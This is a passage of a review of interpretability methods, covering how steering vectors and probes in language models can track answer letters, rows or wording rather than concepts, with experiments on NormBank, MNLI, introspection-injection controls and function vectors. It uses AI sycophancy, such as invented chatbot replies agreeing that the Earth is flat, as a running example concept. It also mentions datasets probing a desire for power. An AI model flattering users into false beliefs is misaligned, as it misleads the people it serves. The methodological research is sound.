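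Some directions also transferred to another model better than others. Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between the models' activations on neutral text. Once mapped, probes for truthfulness and sentiment kept 81% to 91% of the target model's above-chance performance, and mean differences kept 44% to 93% of its steering effect. The maps fitted the concept texts less well than the neutral text, which may account for some of the loss.

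On PopQA, steering and probing agreed better. On questions where the models' wrong answers had varied, steering towards "unknown" along the mean difference raised abstention by 44 percentage points in Llama, 30 in Qwen and 18 in Gemma. Random directions with the same side effect added 7, 9 and 1 points. The probe's direction added 32, 28 and 18, about as much as the mean difference in Qwen and Gemma. But since most of the "unknown" examples were abstentions, a direction for saying "I don't know" would explain both the probing and steering results. Sadeghi and Becker did not estimate a direction from wrong answers alone, which would have excluded abstentions from the training examples.

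## Steering tests that change the answer key

Researchers can test whether a vector follows the concept, the identifier or the row by keeping the vector fixed and changing the answer key. As the flat-Earth example showed, they can't tell which it follows from a gain under the key used to build it.

### Vectors that work better for one letter

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, 2024) measured how much the effect of steering varies from one question to the next. They applied contrastive activation addition to Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat, using 40 datasets of two-option questions. Most of the datasets test for a trait or goal, such as short-sightedness or a desire for power. When building the vectors, they put the option that showed the behaviour under A in half of the questions and under B in the other half. If the options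 were "Yes" and "No", they balanced those words too.

They added each vector at the last token of the prompt, at seven strengths $\lambda$ from −1.5 to 1.5. At each strength they recorded the logit difference

$$m(\lambda)=z_{+}-z_{-},$$

where $z_+$ is the logit of the letter beside the option with the behaviour and $z_-$ is the logit of the other letter. Steerability is the slope of the straight line that best fits $m$ against $\lambda$. If the logit difference rises from −2 at $\lambda=-1$ to 0 at $\lambda=1$, for example, the steerability is 1. A negative slope means that the vector moves the answer the wrong way.

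The slopes varied widely in all 40 datasets, and each had some questions with negative slopes. In several datasets, the vector moved the answer the wrong way on almost half of the questions. When the researchers searched the layers again for the worst datasets, they almost always found the same best layer, so a poor choice of layer doesn't explain this.

Part of the variation depended on how the question presented the behaviour. Vectors generally worked better when the answer showing the behaviour was "Yes" than when it was "No". Letters had no such general effect, but in individual datasets vectors worked better with one letter or the other. For example, the vector for accepting a neutral change of goals worked better when option B showed the behaviour. The letter and the words "Yes" and "No" explained a large part of the variation in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

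Tan and colleagues call this steerability bias. It differs from the identifier bias of an unsteered model, as a simple equation shows. Let $s$ be +1 if the behaviour is under A and −1 if it is under B, and let

$$m(\lambda)=m_0+b\,s+\lambda\,(k+d\,s).$$

Here $m_0$ is the model's preference for the behaviour, $b$ is its ordinary preference for A, $k$ is the average effect of steering and $d$ is the steerability bias. If $k=0.5$ and $d=0.8$, the slope is 1.3 on questions where option A shows the behaviour and −0.3 on questions where option B does. The average slope is 0.5, so the vector appears to work, but it moves the answer the wrong way on half of the questions.

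Correcting the unsteered model's preference for certain letters, as PriDe does, removes $b$ but leaves both slopes unchanged. Estimating a new correction at each steering strength would also remove steering's average letter effect from the scores, but the vector itself would still push the model toward one letter.

The bias remains after balancing. Balancing cancels the difference between the states at A and at B, but the rest of the vector can still affect the two letters unequally when the researcher adds it. Tan and colleagues did not establish the cause. Their prompts always listed A before B, so the bias towards a letter could be a bias towards a row.

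### A frozen vector under new keys

Gao and colleagues tested the opposite kind of vector, built under a single answer key. They used NormBank, a collection of social norms that depend on context. For example, cooking food on a boat is expected for the chef but taboo for the engineer. Each scenario is labeled taboo, normal or expected.

The extraction prompt gives a scenario, asks how to classify the behaviour, lists the options A (taboo), B (normal) and C (expected), and ends in "Answer:" with no letter after it. The researchers subtracted the state for the engineer from the state for the chef at this last token and averaged the differences over up to 2,048 pairs. They did this for three contrasts (taboo to normal, taboo to expected and normal to expected) in 7- to 9-billion-parameter models from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families. They then kept the vectors, layer and steering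 strength fixed and changed only how the test questions presented the options.

With three options, the label, the identifier and the row can each point to a different answer. Take the vector from taboo to expected. Under the original key, "expected" is C and is in the third row. One of the test layouts in the paper looks like this:

| Displayed row | Identifier | Position in X, Y, Z | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
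| 1 | Z | third | normal |
| 2 | X | first | expected |
| 3 | Y | second | taboo |

If the vector follows the label, it raises X, which now stands for "expected". If it follows the identifier, it raises Z, the third symbol in the new set, as C was in the original. If it follows the row, it raises Y, which is now at the bottom of the list.

The researchers measured each effect relative to the option that the vector should lower. The label effect is the change in $\log P(X)-\log P(Y)$, because Y now stands for "taboo". The identifier effect is the change in $\log P(Z)-\log P(X)$, because "taboo" used to be A, the first symbol. The row effect is the change in $\log P(Y)-\log P(Z)$, because "taboo" used to be at the top.

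### What the vector follows when the letters change meaning

In their main test, Gao and colleagues kept A, B and C in their usual rows and tried all six ways of assigning the labels. The table gives averages over the four models and three contrasts, after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length.

| A | B | C | Identifier effect | Label effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| taboo | normal | expected | 4.63 | 4.63 |
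| expected | taboo | normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| normal | expected | taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| normal | taboo | expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| taboo | expected | normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| expected | normal | taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

The first row of results comes from the test that researchers usually run. An effect of 4.63 multiplies the odds of choosing the target option over the other one by about 100. Under the five new keys, the identifier effect stayed between 3.00 and 4.13, while the label effect ranged from −0.97 to 2.18. Under two of the keys, the vectors made the models less likely to choose the label they were supposed to promote.

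The vectors did have some effect on the labels. If a vector raised and lowered the letters by fixed amounts, whatever they stood for, its label effect would average exactly zero over the six keys, because each label is paired with each letter equally often. But the average is about 1.0. By the same argument, the average identifier effect, about 3.6, excludes any fixed effect on the labels. The two averages add up to 4.6, almost exactly the gain under the original key, so about a fifth of that gain seems to follow the label and the rest seems to follow the letter or its row.

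Gao and colleagues found the same pattern with a method like inference-time intervention, which adds vectors to the outputs of selected attention heads. The method worked under the original key in three models, with a gain of 7.54. In those models, the identifier effect under the new keys was 6.26 to 7.34, and the label effect was −3.05 to 1.71.

### Separating the letter from its row

To separate identifiers from rows, Gao and colleagues combined the six keys with three sets of identifiers (A/B/C, X/Y/Z and 1/2/3) and all six row orders, giving 108 conditions for each vector. The table shows the average effects in each model, this time without subtracting the effect of random vectors.

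| Model | Label | Identifier | Row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.20 | 1.55 | 1.22 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.08 | 0.56 | 0.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.35 | 2.02 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.53 | 1.35 | 0.09 |

The identifier effect was larger than the row effect in every model. It was also larger than the label effect in Llama, Mistral and Gemma, but in Qwen the label effect was the largest.

Qwen's result depends partly on which conditions are tested. In a test with only A, B and C in fixed rows, Qwen's vectors, like the other models', favoured the old identifiers over the labels at the same layer. That test counts any effect of the row as an effect of the identifier, and Qwen has by far the largest row effect. The 108 conditions remove the row from the comparison and include symbols to which the vectors respond less.

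The identifier effect shrank when the options were labeled with symbols other than A/B/C. In Mistral, it fell from 4.68 with A/B/C to 0.97 with X/Y/Z and 0.32 with digits. In Gemma, it fell from 3.36 to 0.28 and 0.42, and in Qwen from 2.66 to 1.55 and 0.43. Much of the effect is therefore specific to the letters in the extraction prompts. Some of it does transfer, since a vector built with C also raises Z or 3, and this resembles the partly positional code in Chinchilla's attention heads. Gao and colleagues caution that following an identifier in this sense doesn't show that a model represents an abstract position in a list.

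A model that can't follow a new key might rely on familiar letters, so the researchers checked whether the models could match identifiers to their meanings. They asked questions such as which identifier means "taboo", and left out a combination of key and symbols if a model got more than one of nine questions wrong. Of the 72 combinations, 62 passed. Including the other 10 didn't change which effect was larger in any model.

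Without steering, the models classified only 47% to 51% of the scenarios correctly on average, compared with 33% for guessing. But the result also held on the 309 pairs that at least one model classified correctly under all six keys. When Gao and colleagues counted only the pairs on which each model itself met this standard, the identifier effect averaged 1.46 and exceeded the label effect by 0.43.

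### Other questions

The pattern was similar on MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Under each of the five new keys, the average identifier effect was positive (1.27 to 3.06) and larger than the label effect (−0.47 to 2.53).

Qwen was again the exception, with a larger label effect under all five keys, by 1.97 on average. The identifier effect was larger by 3.09 in Gemma, 2.65 in Mistral and 1.27 in Llama. Accuracy on the task doesn't explain this well. Qwen was the most accurate model under some keys, at up to 83%, but Gemma was second, at 64% to 67%, and had the largest difference in favour of the identifier. Without Gemma, the identifier effect would be larger on average under only three of the five keys.

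Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of actions labelled bad, ok or good, gave the opposite result. Averaged over the models, the label effect was positive and larger than the identifier effect under all five new keys. Measured in probability, the label effect was between 7 and 20 percentage points and the identifier effect was between −2 and 10.

This experiment differed in more than its subject. The pairs compared unrelated actions, so the vectors could include differences in topic, and the researchers used a different steering strength and prompt. In three of the four models, they also took the vectors from an earlier layer, about halfway through the model instead of three quarters. The choice of layer could matter, because vectors from halfway through the models favoured the label on NormBank too.

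### Where in the model the letter enters

Gao and colleagues repeated the A/B/C test on NormBank at four depths, scaling the vectors from every depth to the same length. They measured the effects as differences in probability, which the table shows in percentage points. The last two columns are averages over the new keys.

| Depth | Gain under the original key | Identifier effect | Identifier effect minus label effect |
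|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 23.8 | 6.5 | −6.1 |
| 62.5% | 24.1 | 13.0 | 9.8 |
| 75% | 30.5 | 21.5 | 23.6 |
| 87.5% | 17.1 | 16.0 | 20.8 |

A vector from 50% depth and one from 62.5% depth would look about equally good in an ordinary test, with gains of 23.8 and 24.1 points. But on average, the earlier vector followed the labels more and the later one followed the letters more. The depth at which this changed varied by model. Llama and Mistral already favoured the letters at 62.5%, while Qwen and Gemma did so only later.

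This trend fits the order of events in Olmo, where information about the chosen option reached the last token before most of the increase in the letter's logit. A researcher who chooses a layer by its gain under the original key can therefore pick one where the vector mostly carries the letter. On NormBank, the layer with the largest gain also had the largest identifier effect.

The choice of token mattered even more than the choice of layer. The researchers built another set of vectors from the last token of the scenario, which comes before the question and the options. With these vectors, the identifier effect under the new keys fell from 21.8 to 0.4 points, a drop of 98.3%. Rescaling them to the length of the original vectors or adding them at the token they came from did not restore the effect.

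The earlier vectors, taken at the end of the scenario, did not carry the letter, but they did not control the label either. Their label effect was 0.7 points, compared with 1.7 for the original vectors, and they hardly changed the distribution over the options. At that point the prompt has asked for a behaviour to be classified but has not yet listed the three categories, so the model may not have classified it yet. The information may also be present in a form that adding an average difference doesn't bring out. The experiment shows that the letter enters the vector after the scenario, but it did not produce a vector that steers by the concept.

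### The part of the vector that moves the letters

To find which part of a vector produces the identifier effect, Gao and colleagues looked for the directions that change the letters' logits most. For two letters $a$ and $b$, the gradient

$$g=\nabla_h\,(z_a-z_b)$$

is the direction in which a small change to the state $h$ most increases the logit of $a$ relative to $b$. The researchers computed such gradients for many prompts and found 4 to 16 directions in each model that captured most of them. They then split each steering vector into the part that lies along these directions, $v_\parallel$, and the rest, $v_\perp$.

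The first part has only 15.4% of the vector's squared length, but on its own it kept 96.3% of the identifier effect. The rest, with 84.6% of the squared length, kept 1.0%, and scaling it up to the vector's full length did not help.

Some of this follows from the way the researchers chose the directions. For a small push, the change in the difference between two logits is approximately

$$\Delta(z_a-z_b)\approx\alpha\,g\cdot v,$$

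and $g\cdot v_\perp$ is close to zero by construction. Any vector that changes the letters, including a perfect concept vector, would have to do so mainly through the part along the gradients. The 96.3% therefore locates the effect, but it isn't separate evidence that the vector follows the letter instead of the label. That evidence comes from changing the key.

The 15.4% is more informative because these models have thousands of dimensions, and a random direction would have well under 1% of its squared length along 16 of them. The steering vectors point towards the letters' logits far more than chance would predict, even though their builders wanted a direction for social norms. Their direction within this 16-dimensional space also matters. Random vectors from the same space, with the same length as $v_\parallel$, disturbed the answers almost as much overall but had an identifier effect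 of only 0.9 points, compared with 20.7 for $v_\parallel$.

A vector that contains no information about norms can produce the same effect. The researchers averaged the gradients that favour the target's old letter and scaled the result to the length of the steering vector. This raised the identifier effect to 41.7 points, almost twice that of the original vector. A vector can therefore score highly under the original key without containing any information about the concept.

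### A vector averaged over all six keys

All of these NormBank vectors came from questions with one fixed answer key, so they were bound to contain the upcoming answer letters as well as the norm. The experiment may therefore only recover a confound that the researchers introduced. It shows how a fixed key affects a vector, but counterbalancing the key might have produced quite different vectors.

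Gao and colleagues tested this in an appendix. For every model and contrast, they built one vector under each of the six keys, averaged the six and scaled the result to the original vector's length. They then repeated all 108 conditions. The table shows the identifier effect minus the label effect, so negative numbers mean the vector follows the label more than the identifier.

| Model | Vector from one key | Vector from six keys |
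|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.66 | −2.96 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 | −0.17 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.67 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.82 | −0.86 |
| Average | 0.58 | −0.96 |

The critic is largely right about these vectors. Averaging over the keys moved all four models towards the label, and only Mistral still favoured the identifier slightly. Averaging also reduced the gain in the usual test, which uses the original key, from 4.62 to 1.26, so a researcher who compared the two vectors only under that key would have discarded the better one.

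The drop is about as large as the earlier estimate predicts. That estimate put the part of the original gain that follows the label at about 1.0. The averaged vectors were about 75% as long as the vectors they were made from, so the researchers lengthened them by about a third. This would raise a label effect of 1.0 to roughly 1.4, not far from the measured 1.26.

This does not establish that the averaged vector represents the norm. The researchers tested it with the same six keys they used to build it, although the other symbols and row orders were new. The words "taboo", "normal" and "expected" also kept their meanings throughout, so the vector could represent the word instead of the judgement. When the models had to answer with the word, the averaged vector had a larger effect than the original one (3.91 against 2.85), but a vector built from the label words alone, without any scenario,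 had an effect of 2.62. This bare-word vector had little effect in the other answer formats (0.11 to 0.28), which suggests that words alone do not explain the averaged vector's effect on letter answers.

Neither vector made the models better at judging norms. Gao and colleagues added the same vector to both scenarios in a pair and checked whether the model still favoured "expected" more strongly for the chef than for the engineer. The share of pairs in the right order fell with both vectors in every answer format, by an average of 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points. Steering towards "expected" pushed the answer in that direction whether or not the scenario called for it. Applying the same push to both scenarios need not improve their ranking, but it can easily look like better judgement if the test includes only scenarios where the target label is correct.

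Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of swapping the answer letters on vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues, which were derived from supplied answers. They tested the vectors for hallucination and refusal in Llama 2 7B and 13B Chat, with up to 50 questions for each behaviour. With A and B exchanged, the effect on the behaviour was 0.94 to 1.10 times its original size. A vector that mainly followed the letters could not produce this result, so contrastive activation addition does not always produce such vectors. An average can still hide a steerability bias, because a vector can work well for A and badly for B both before and after the exchange.

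Tests under new keys are therefore still necessary when extraction is counterbalanced. Yu and colleagues do both when they measure answer letters, averaging the states and the probabilities over the two orders of the options.

### Injecting a vector into unrelated questions

A researcher can test whether a vector pushes a model towards "yes" by injecting the same vector while the model answers unrelated yes-or-no questions. Lindsey (2026) used this control in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, an Anthropic study of whether the company's Claude models can notice that someone has changed their activations.

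Lindsey built a vector for a word such as "bread" by recording the model's internal state at the end of a request to talk about bread and subtracting the average state for 100 other words. He told the model that he would inject a "thought" on half of the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. In 100 trials without an injection, Claude Opus 4.1 never reported a thought. When he injected the vector at the best layer and strength, the model reported a thought and named the right concept in about 20% of trials.

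The vector could have produced the "yes" without any detection, either by making affirmative answers more likely or by lowering the model's confidence in its usual "no". Once the model had answered "yes", the vector could have led it to mention bread. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking 20 unrelated questions to which the correct answer is "no". Half were factual, such as whether most spiders have six legs, and half were about the model, such as whether it can make phone calls. The injections did not increase the number of affirmative answers in Opus 4.1. Very strong injections made its answers incoherent, but the strength used in the main experiment did not.

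Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the control in two large open models, Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. They asked each of the 20 questions 750 times with different vectors, layers and strengths. On most questions, the models said "yes" in fewer than 3% of trials. But when asked whether it has a special interest in fruits, Qwen said "yes" 22.7% of the time. When Qwen claimed to detect a thought but named the wrong concept, it also said "apple" about three quarters of the time.

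Questions that resembled the original one gave different results. Lederman and Mahowald kept the explanation that something would happen on half of the trials, but changed what would happen. At one layer and strength, Qwen said in 29% of trials that it had hands it could feel. It also said in 16.3% of trials with coherent answers that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, injecting a vector made the models about as likely to say that another model had received a thought as to say that they had.

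So the unrelated questions can rule out a general push towards "yes", but not one that appears only in prompts of a certain kind. Lederman and Mahowald still see evidence of detection, because at the layers they consider most reliable, Qwen answered "yes" to the original question more often than to any of the substitutes. The substitutes are the more relevant baseline, because if a vector raises the rate of "yes" answers to 29% on an absurd question in the same format, a rate of 29% on the real question would be no evidence of detection.

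*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows another weakness of easy control questions. Injecting a concept changed the probability of "yes" by less than 0.2% on questions with an obvious answer, but by up to 25.8% on questions that the model often gets wrong. The largest change on a question about injection was 39.1%, though in several conditions the probability changed more on the questions that the model often gets wrong than on those about injection.

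This is partly a result of measuring the effect in probabilities. Suppose a vector adds 2 to the log-odds of "yes" on every question. If the probability of "yes" was 0.01%, it rises to 0.07%, which looks like no effect. If it was 30%, it rises to 76%. A control with only easy questions could therefore miss a general push toward "yes" that decides the answer whenever the model is unsure. Comparing log-odds avoids this problem, and so does choosing control questions with about the same initial probability of "yes" as the main question.

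Lederman and Mahowald made this kind of comparison by converting the states in each layer into probabilities. In trials where the models denied detecting an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in trials without an injection. On the unrelated questions, the ratio stayed at or below its usual level at most layers. This is better evidence against a general push in these two models than the small number of "yes" answers. It does not rule out a push that depends on the format, because the comparison left out the questions about hands or cows.

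In Lindsey's main experiment, the model always reports an injection by answering "yes". If the question instead asked whether the model's activations were free of injected thoughts, a model that detects the injection should answer "no". A vector that only favours "yes" would instead make the model deny the injection.

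## Whether a direction survives new wording and open-ended answers

Changing the answer key changes what the letters stand for, but the options keep the same wording and the model still has to pick one. A vector that tracks the label under every key may therefore be tracking the words that express the concept, or it may work only when the prompt lists options.

Surface wording is the words, length and style of the options, instructions and answers. Format is the form the model's answer has to take, such as a letter, a written-out option or free text. A researcher can change the wording alone by replacing "Agree" with "That's correct", or the format alone by asking the model to write "Agree" instead of its letter.

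Suppose a researcher builds a sycophancy vector from a chatbot's replies to a user who believes the Earth is flat. If most of the sycophantic replies contain phrases such as "you're right", the vector may track only phrases of agreement. Four invented replies show the difference between using such phrases and being sycophantic.

| Reply | Sycophantic? | Phrase of agreement? |
|---|---|---|
| "You're right, the Earth is flat." | yes | yes |
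| "The Earth is flat, as the horizon shows." | yes | no |
| "You're right that the horizon looks flat, but the Earth is round." | no | yes |
| "The Earth is round." | no | no |

If the dataset has only the first and last kinds of reply, the phrase "You're right" coincides with the concept in every pair, just as the letter does under a single answer key. Reply length can also coincide with the concept, because a correction often comes with an explanation. With all four kinds, a direction for sycophancy should score the two replies that call the Earth flat highly, while a direction for the phrase should give high scores to the two that begin with "You're right".

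### Contrast pairs that control the wording

Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, list ways contrasting prompts can differ by accident, including length, sentence structure, answer format and how many words they share. They automated building prompt pairs, but only to steer a model from one word to a related one, such as from "treasury" to "bank".

Each prompt asks the model to guess a word from clues, so the word never appears in the prompt. The clues for "bank" might be "money", "finance", "teller" and "account". The clues for "treasury" might be "money", "finance", "bonds" and "reserve". The shared clues keep both prompts in the same subject area, and the other clues distinguish the two words. GPT-4o writes 500 pairs of clue lists for each pair of words, and four filters remove the unsuitable ones.

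1. The first filter drops a pair if a clue is one of the two words, a variant of either or a near-synonym. It also drops vague clues such as "thing" and lists whose lengths differ by more than two tokens.
2. GPT-4o checks the remaining pairs for further problems, such as lists that have drifted into different domains or shared clues that fit only one of the words.
3. A probe tests whether the model's final-layer states distinguish the two lists. Pairs go if its AUC is below 0.70.
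4. The last filter merges near-duplicates.

About 130 of the 500 pairs remain. The states in a pair may differ because of the concept or because of a leftover difference in wording. The third filter doesn't separate these two causes, so it may favour pairs with a leftover difference in wording.

Wang and colleagues tested the vectors in Llama 3.1 8B by having another model rate, from 0 to 2, how far each one moved sentence completions towards its target word. The average was 1.28 for sentences that called for the target, 0.66 for sentences that called for the related word, and 0.18 for unrelated sentences. A baseline vector, the difference between the two words' input embeddings (the vectors that stand for the words before the first layer), scored 0.43 on sentences that called for the target. The clue-based vectors therefore do more than this word difference, but the baseline was at a disadvantage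 because the researchers added it at layer 11, where the model may represent words differently than at the input.

The low score on unrelated sentences doesn't rule out a fixed push towards the word "bank" either, for the same reason that easy control questions can miss a push towards "yes". Because the target is itself a word, this test can hardly separate the concept from the wording. Wang and colleagues also report a smaller set of experiments in which clue lists could steer models from sycophantic to honest answers.

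For broader behaviours, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of answers that differ in as few words as possible. A language model first writes questions about a concept such as autonomy. It then rewrites each question towards a related concept, so that the phrasing doesn't hint at the original one. Finally, it writes one answer that expresses the original concept and one that expresses the opposite. Human annotators review the results.

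Such minimal-difference pairs hold length, sentence structure and most of the vocabulary fixed, but the few words that change still coincide with the concept. "The Earth is flat" and "The Earth is round" differ in one word, so that pair alone cannot separate the falsehood of the claim from the presence of the word "flat". The researcher also has to vary how the concept is worded from pair to pair, so that no single phrase always accompanies it.

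If a phrase appears more often in one set of replies than in the other, its effect stays in the mean difference, just as an unbalanced letter's does. If "you're right" appears in 60% of the sycophantic replies and 10% of the honest ones, about half of the phrase's effect remains in the difference, so the researcher has to counterbalance phrases too.

### How long word identity influences hidden states

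It would be convenient if the middle and later layers of a model represented meaning and no longer reflected the exact words. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, tested this with groups of three texts: an original $a$, a paraphrase $p$ and a distractor $d$ that shares many words with the original but means something else. For "The Earth is flat", the paraphrase could be "Our planet has the shape of a disc" and the distractor "The Earth is round". A layer passes if its vectors for the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

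$$\operatorname{dist}(a,p)<\min\{\operatorname{dist}(a,d),\operatorname{dist}(p,d)\}.$$

With random vectors, a third of the groups would pass. The researchers tested Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 models before and after instruction tuning, and two models trained specifically to place texts with similar meanings close together. In the Llama and Gemma models, shared words caused failures at every depth, though less often in the later layers, especially after instruction tuning. The two specialised models were nearly perfect when the distractor named a different entity, but often failed when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation between two things.

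When the distractors named different entities, vectors from the last token failed more often than vectors averaged over all tokens. Steering vectors often come from a single token, so they may be more prone to this failure.

Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear probes to identify each token from its own hidden state. The probes did this easily in the earliest layers and had the most trouble around the middle. They improved somewhat in later layers, then got worse near the output. Yet shared words misled the comparison of meanings most often in the middle layers, and scores on several tests of meaning also dipped there. A layer can therefore place texts close together because they share words, even when those words are hard to identify from its hidden states.

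The vectors of Panickssery and colleagues worked best at about 40% of the depth of Llama 2 7B, and on NormBank the vectors from halfway through the models followed the answer letters less than later ones did. Using vectors from the middle of a model may therefore reduce the influence of the letter but not that of the wording, though this is only a possibility because the studies used different models. The distance between two vectors also combines everything in them, so it can follow the words even if one particular direction follows the meaning. To test this, a researcher would have to score the paraphrases and distractors along the concept direction itself.

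### Function vectors and concept vectors

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) compared the attention heads that make a model perform a task with the heads that represent the task the same way in every format. It used seven word relations, including antonyms, synonyms, and cause and effect. Each relation appeared in open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and English multiple-choice prompts. An open-ended prompt gives five example pairs, such as "resistant" and "susceptible", and then the first word of a new pair for the model to complete. A multiple-choice prompt gives three examples with four lettered options each, and ends with an opening bracket, after which the model has to write a letter.

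A function vector comes from the heads that affect the answer. The researchers find them by activation patching.

1. They break the relation in a prompt by changing the example words. "Hot → cold, big → small, clean → ?" becomes "house → cold, eagle → small, clean → ?".
2. While the model processes the broken prompt, they replace one head's output with its average output on intact prompts.
3. They measure how much this raises the probability of the right answer, "dirty".

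For a head with output $a$ and average intact output $\bar a$, the effect on a broken prompt $\tilde p$ with right answer $y$ is

$$P(y\mid\tilde p,\ a:=\bar a)-P(y\mid\tilde p).$$

The function vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the largest average effects.

A concept vector comes from heads whose outputs are similar whenever two prompts share a relation. Representational similarity analysis finds these heads without using the model's answers. For each head, it computes the cosine similarity of the outputs for every pair among 1,050 prompts. It then correlates these values with a table that contains 1 if two prompts have the same relation and 0 if they don't, whatever their formats. The concept vector is the sum of the outputs of the heads with the highest correlations.

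The top five heads found by each method did not overlap in any of the four models (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B). Both kinds of head were in similar layers.

#### Why the format dominates function vectors

In Llama 3.1 70B, function vectors from the same type of question had an average cosine similarity of 0.90, so even vectors for different relations were similar. But function vectors for the same relation were nearly perpendicular when one came from open-ended prompts and the other from multiple-choice prompts. Concept vectors grouped mostly by relation, though they retained some information about the type of question, with an average similarity of 0.55 within a type.

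The answer letter doesn't explain this. Opiełka and colleagues also ran multiple-choice prompts that list plain words and ask the model to write one of them, and the function vectors from these prompts still grouped with those from the other multiple-choice prompts. Differences in which heads each format uses don't fully explain it either. Three heads in the 70B model ranked in the top ten for all three formats, and their outputs for one relation were also nearly perpendicular between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts.

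The researchers conclude that function vectors represent something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", with no separate part for "antonym" that a linear method could find in every format. The similarities alone don't establish this. Suppose that a function vector is the sum of a format part $f$ and a relation part $c$,

$$v=f+c,\qquad \|f\|^2=0.9,\quad \|c\|^2=0.1,$$

and that different parts are perpendicular. Two relations in the same format then have a similarity of 0.9. One relation in two formats has a similarity of only 0.1, although both vectors contain exactly the same $c$. Subtracting the average vector of each format before comparing them would show whether such a shared part exists.

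A second patching experiment suggests that at least some information about the relation carries over from one format to another. When the researchers took a head's average output from multiple-choice prompts and put it into broken open-ended English prompts, the best head raised the probability of the right answer by 23 percentage points. In the opposite direction, the best head added only 2 points. The heads used to build the concept vectors were not among the five most effective heads in any combination of formats.

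#### How well each kind steers

The researchers had selected the concept heads for having similar outputs across these same formats, so the grouping by relation partly results from that selection. Their steering test is more independent because it uses new prompts. Each prompt mixes examples of two tasks, such as giving antonyms and translating from English into French, and the model tends to continue with the translation. The researchers add a vector for the other task at the last token.

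For the word "salty", the unsteered 70B model gave a probability of 49% to the start of the French translation and 2% to the English antonym "sweet". The table shows which tokens' probabilities rose most with each antonym vector, in percentage points.

| Prompts used to build the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended English | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| Open-ended French | "su" +31, "dou" +27 | "sweet" +54 |
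| Multiple-choice English | opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The pieces "su" and "dou" begin the French words *sucré* and *doux*, so this function vector carried both the relation and the language. The function vector from multiple-choice prompts mainly carried the format. This example uses a single word, at the layer where each kind of vector worked best, but the averages over 100 prompts for each relation were similar. Function vectors had larger effects than concept vectors when the format matched, but often lost them when it didn't. The effects of concept vectors depended less on the format.

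Function vectors from Spanish prompts raised the probability of French translations almost as much as those from French prompts, which suggests a general signal for a foreign language. With concept vectors, the language of the answer depended on the test prompt. For example, antonym vectors from English prompts made Spanish antonyms more likely when the test prompts were in Spanish.

However, concept vectors hardly worked on prompts without examples. They seem to strengthen a relation that the prompt already contains, whereas function vectors can introduce one. The most stable representation here was different from the one with the most influence on the answer, just as the best directions for probing and steering differed.

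Relations between words are also simpler than sycophancy. A researcher could look for comparable attention heads by asking a model about the same false claims with lettered answers, written-out options and free text, then selecting the heads whose outputs group by sycophancy across all three formats. If a vector built from those heads behaved like these concept vectors, it might increase sycophancy only where the prompt already made the model likely to agree.

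### Forced choice and free association

Free answers aren't necessarily a better guide to a model's internal states than forced choices. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) questioned eight models about 5,000 nouns in two ways. In the forced-choice version, the model saw a noun and 16 others and picked the two most closely related to it. After 313 trials, it had compared the noun with every other noun once. In the free version, the model named any five words it associated with the noun, and did so 126 times. Each version gave a little over 600 usable associations per noun.

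The researchers counted two nouns as similar if the model responded to them in similar ways. They compared these similarities with those between the nouns' hidden states, which they recorded without showing the model the candidate lists. The forced choices matched the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did, and also better predicted the similarities of nouns left out of the fitting.

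Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the gap to how much of the vocabulary the responses cover. A forced choice makes the model compare "dog" with unrelated nouns as well as related ones. In free association the model can respond with any word, so the responses to two nouns may have few words in common. If they are right, forced choice has the advantage because its data are more complete, not because printed options bring out a truer representation. The models also chose words instead of letters, which avoids the confound with A and B. Options also make answers easy to compare in tests for sycophancy, where a free reply may not address the claim at all.

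### Steering vectors in free text

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) cites earlier findings that multiple-choice and long-form questions often measure different behaviours, and that a model may pick an option only because it is the least wrong.

 As a result, a vector that changes the chosen letter may do nothing to a written reply.

Researchers have known about the problem for some time. Panickssery and colleagues published both lettered and open-ended questions for testing their vectors. In 2024, Itamar Pres and colleagues argued in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs* that steering should be tested in contexts that match its intended use, with measures that account for the model's probabilities and with explicit baselines.

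#### Vectors built from written text

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, steered thirteen models while they summarised chat messages, news articles and scientific papers. They built each vector from 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in one property, so no answer letters were involved at any stage. The vectors changed the topic, sentiment and readability of the summaries in all the model families. On news articles, steering at strength 2 raised the average sentiment of Llama 1B's summaries from −0.08 to 0.79, where 0 is neutral, and steering at strength −2 lowered it to −0.55. Asking for optimism in the prompt raised the average only to 0.27, though in larger models prompts worked about as well as vectors.

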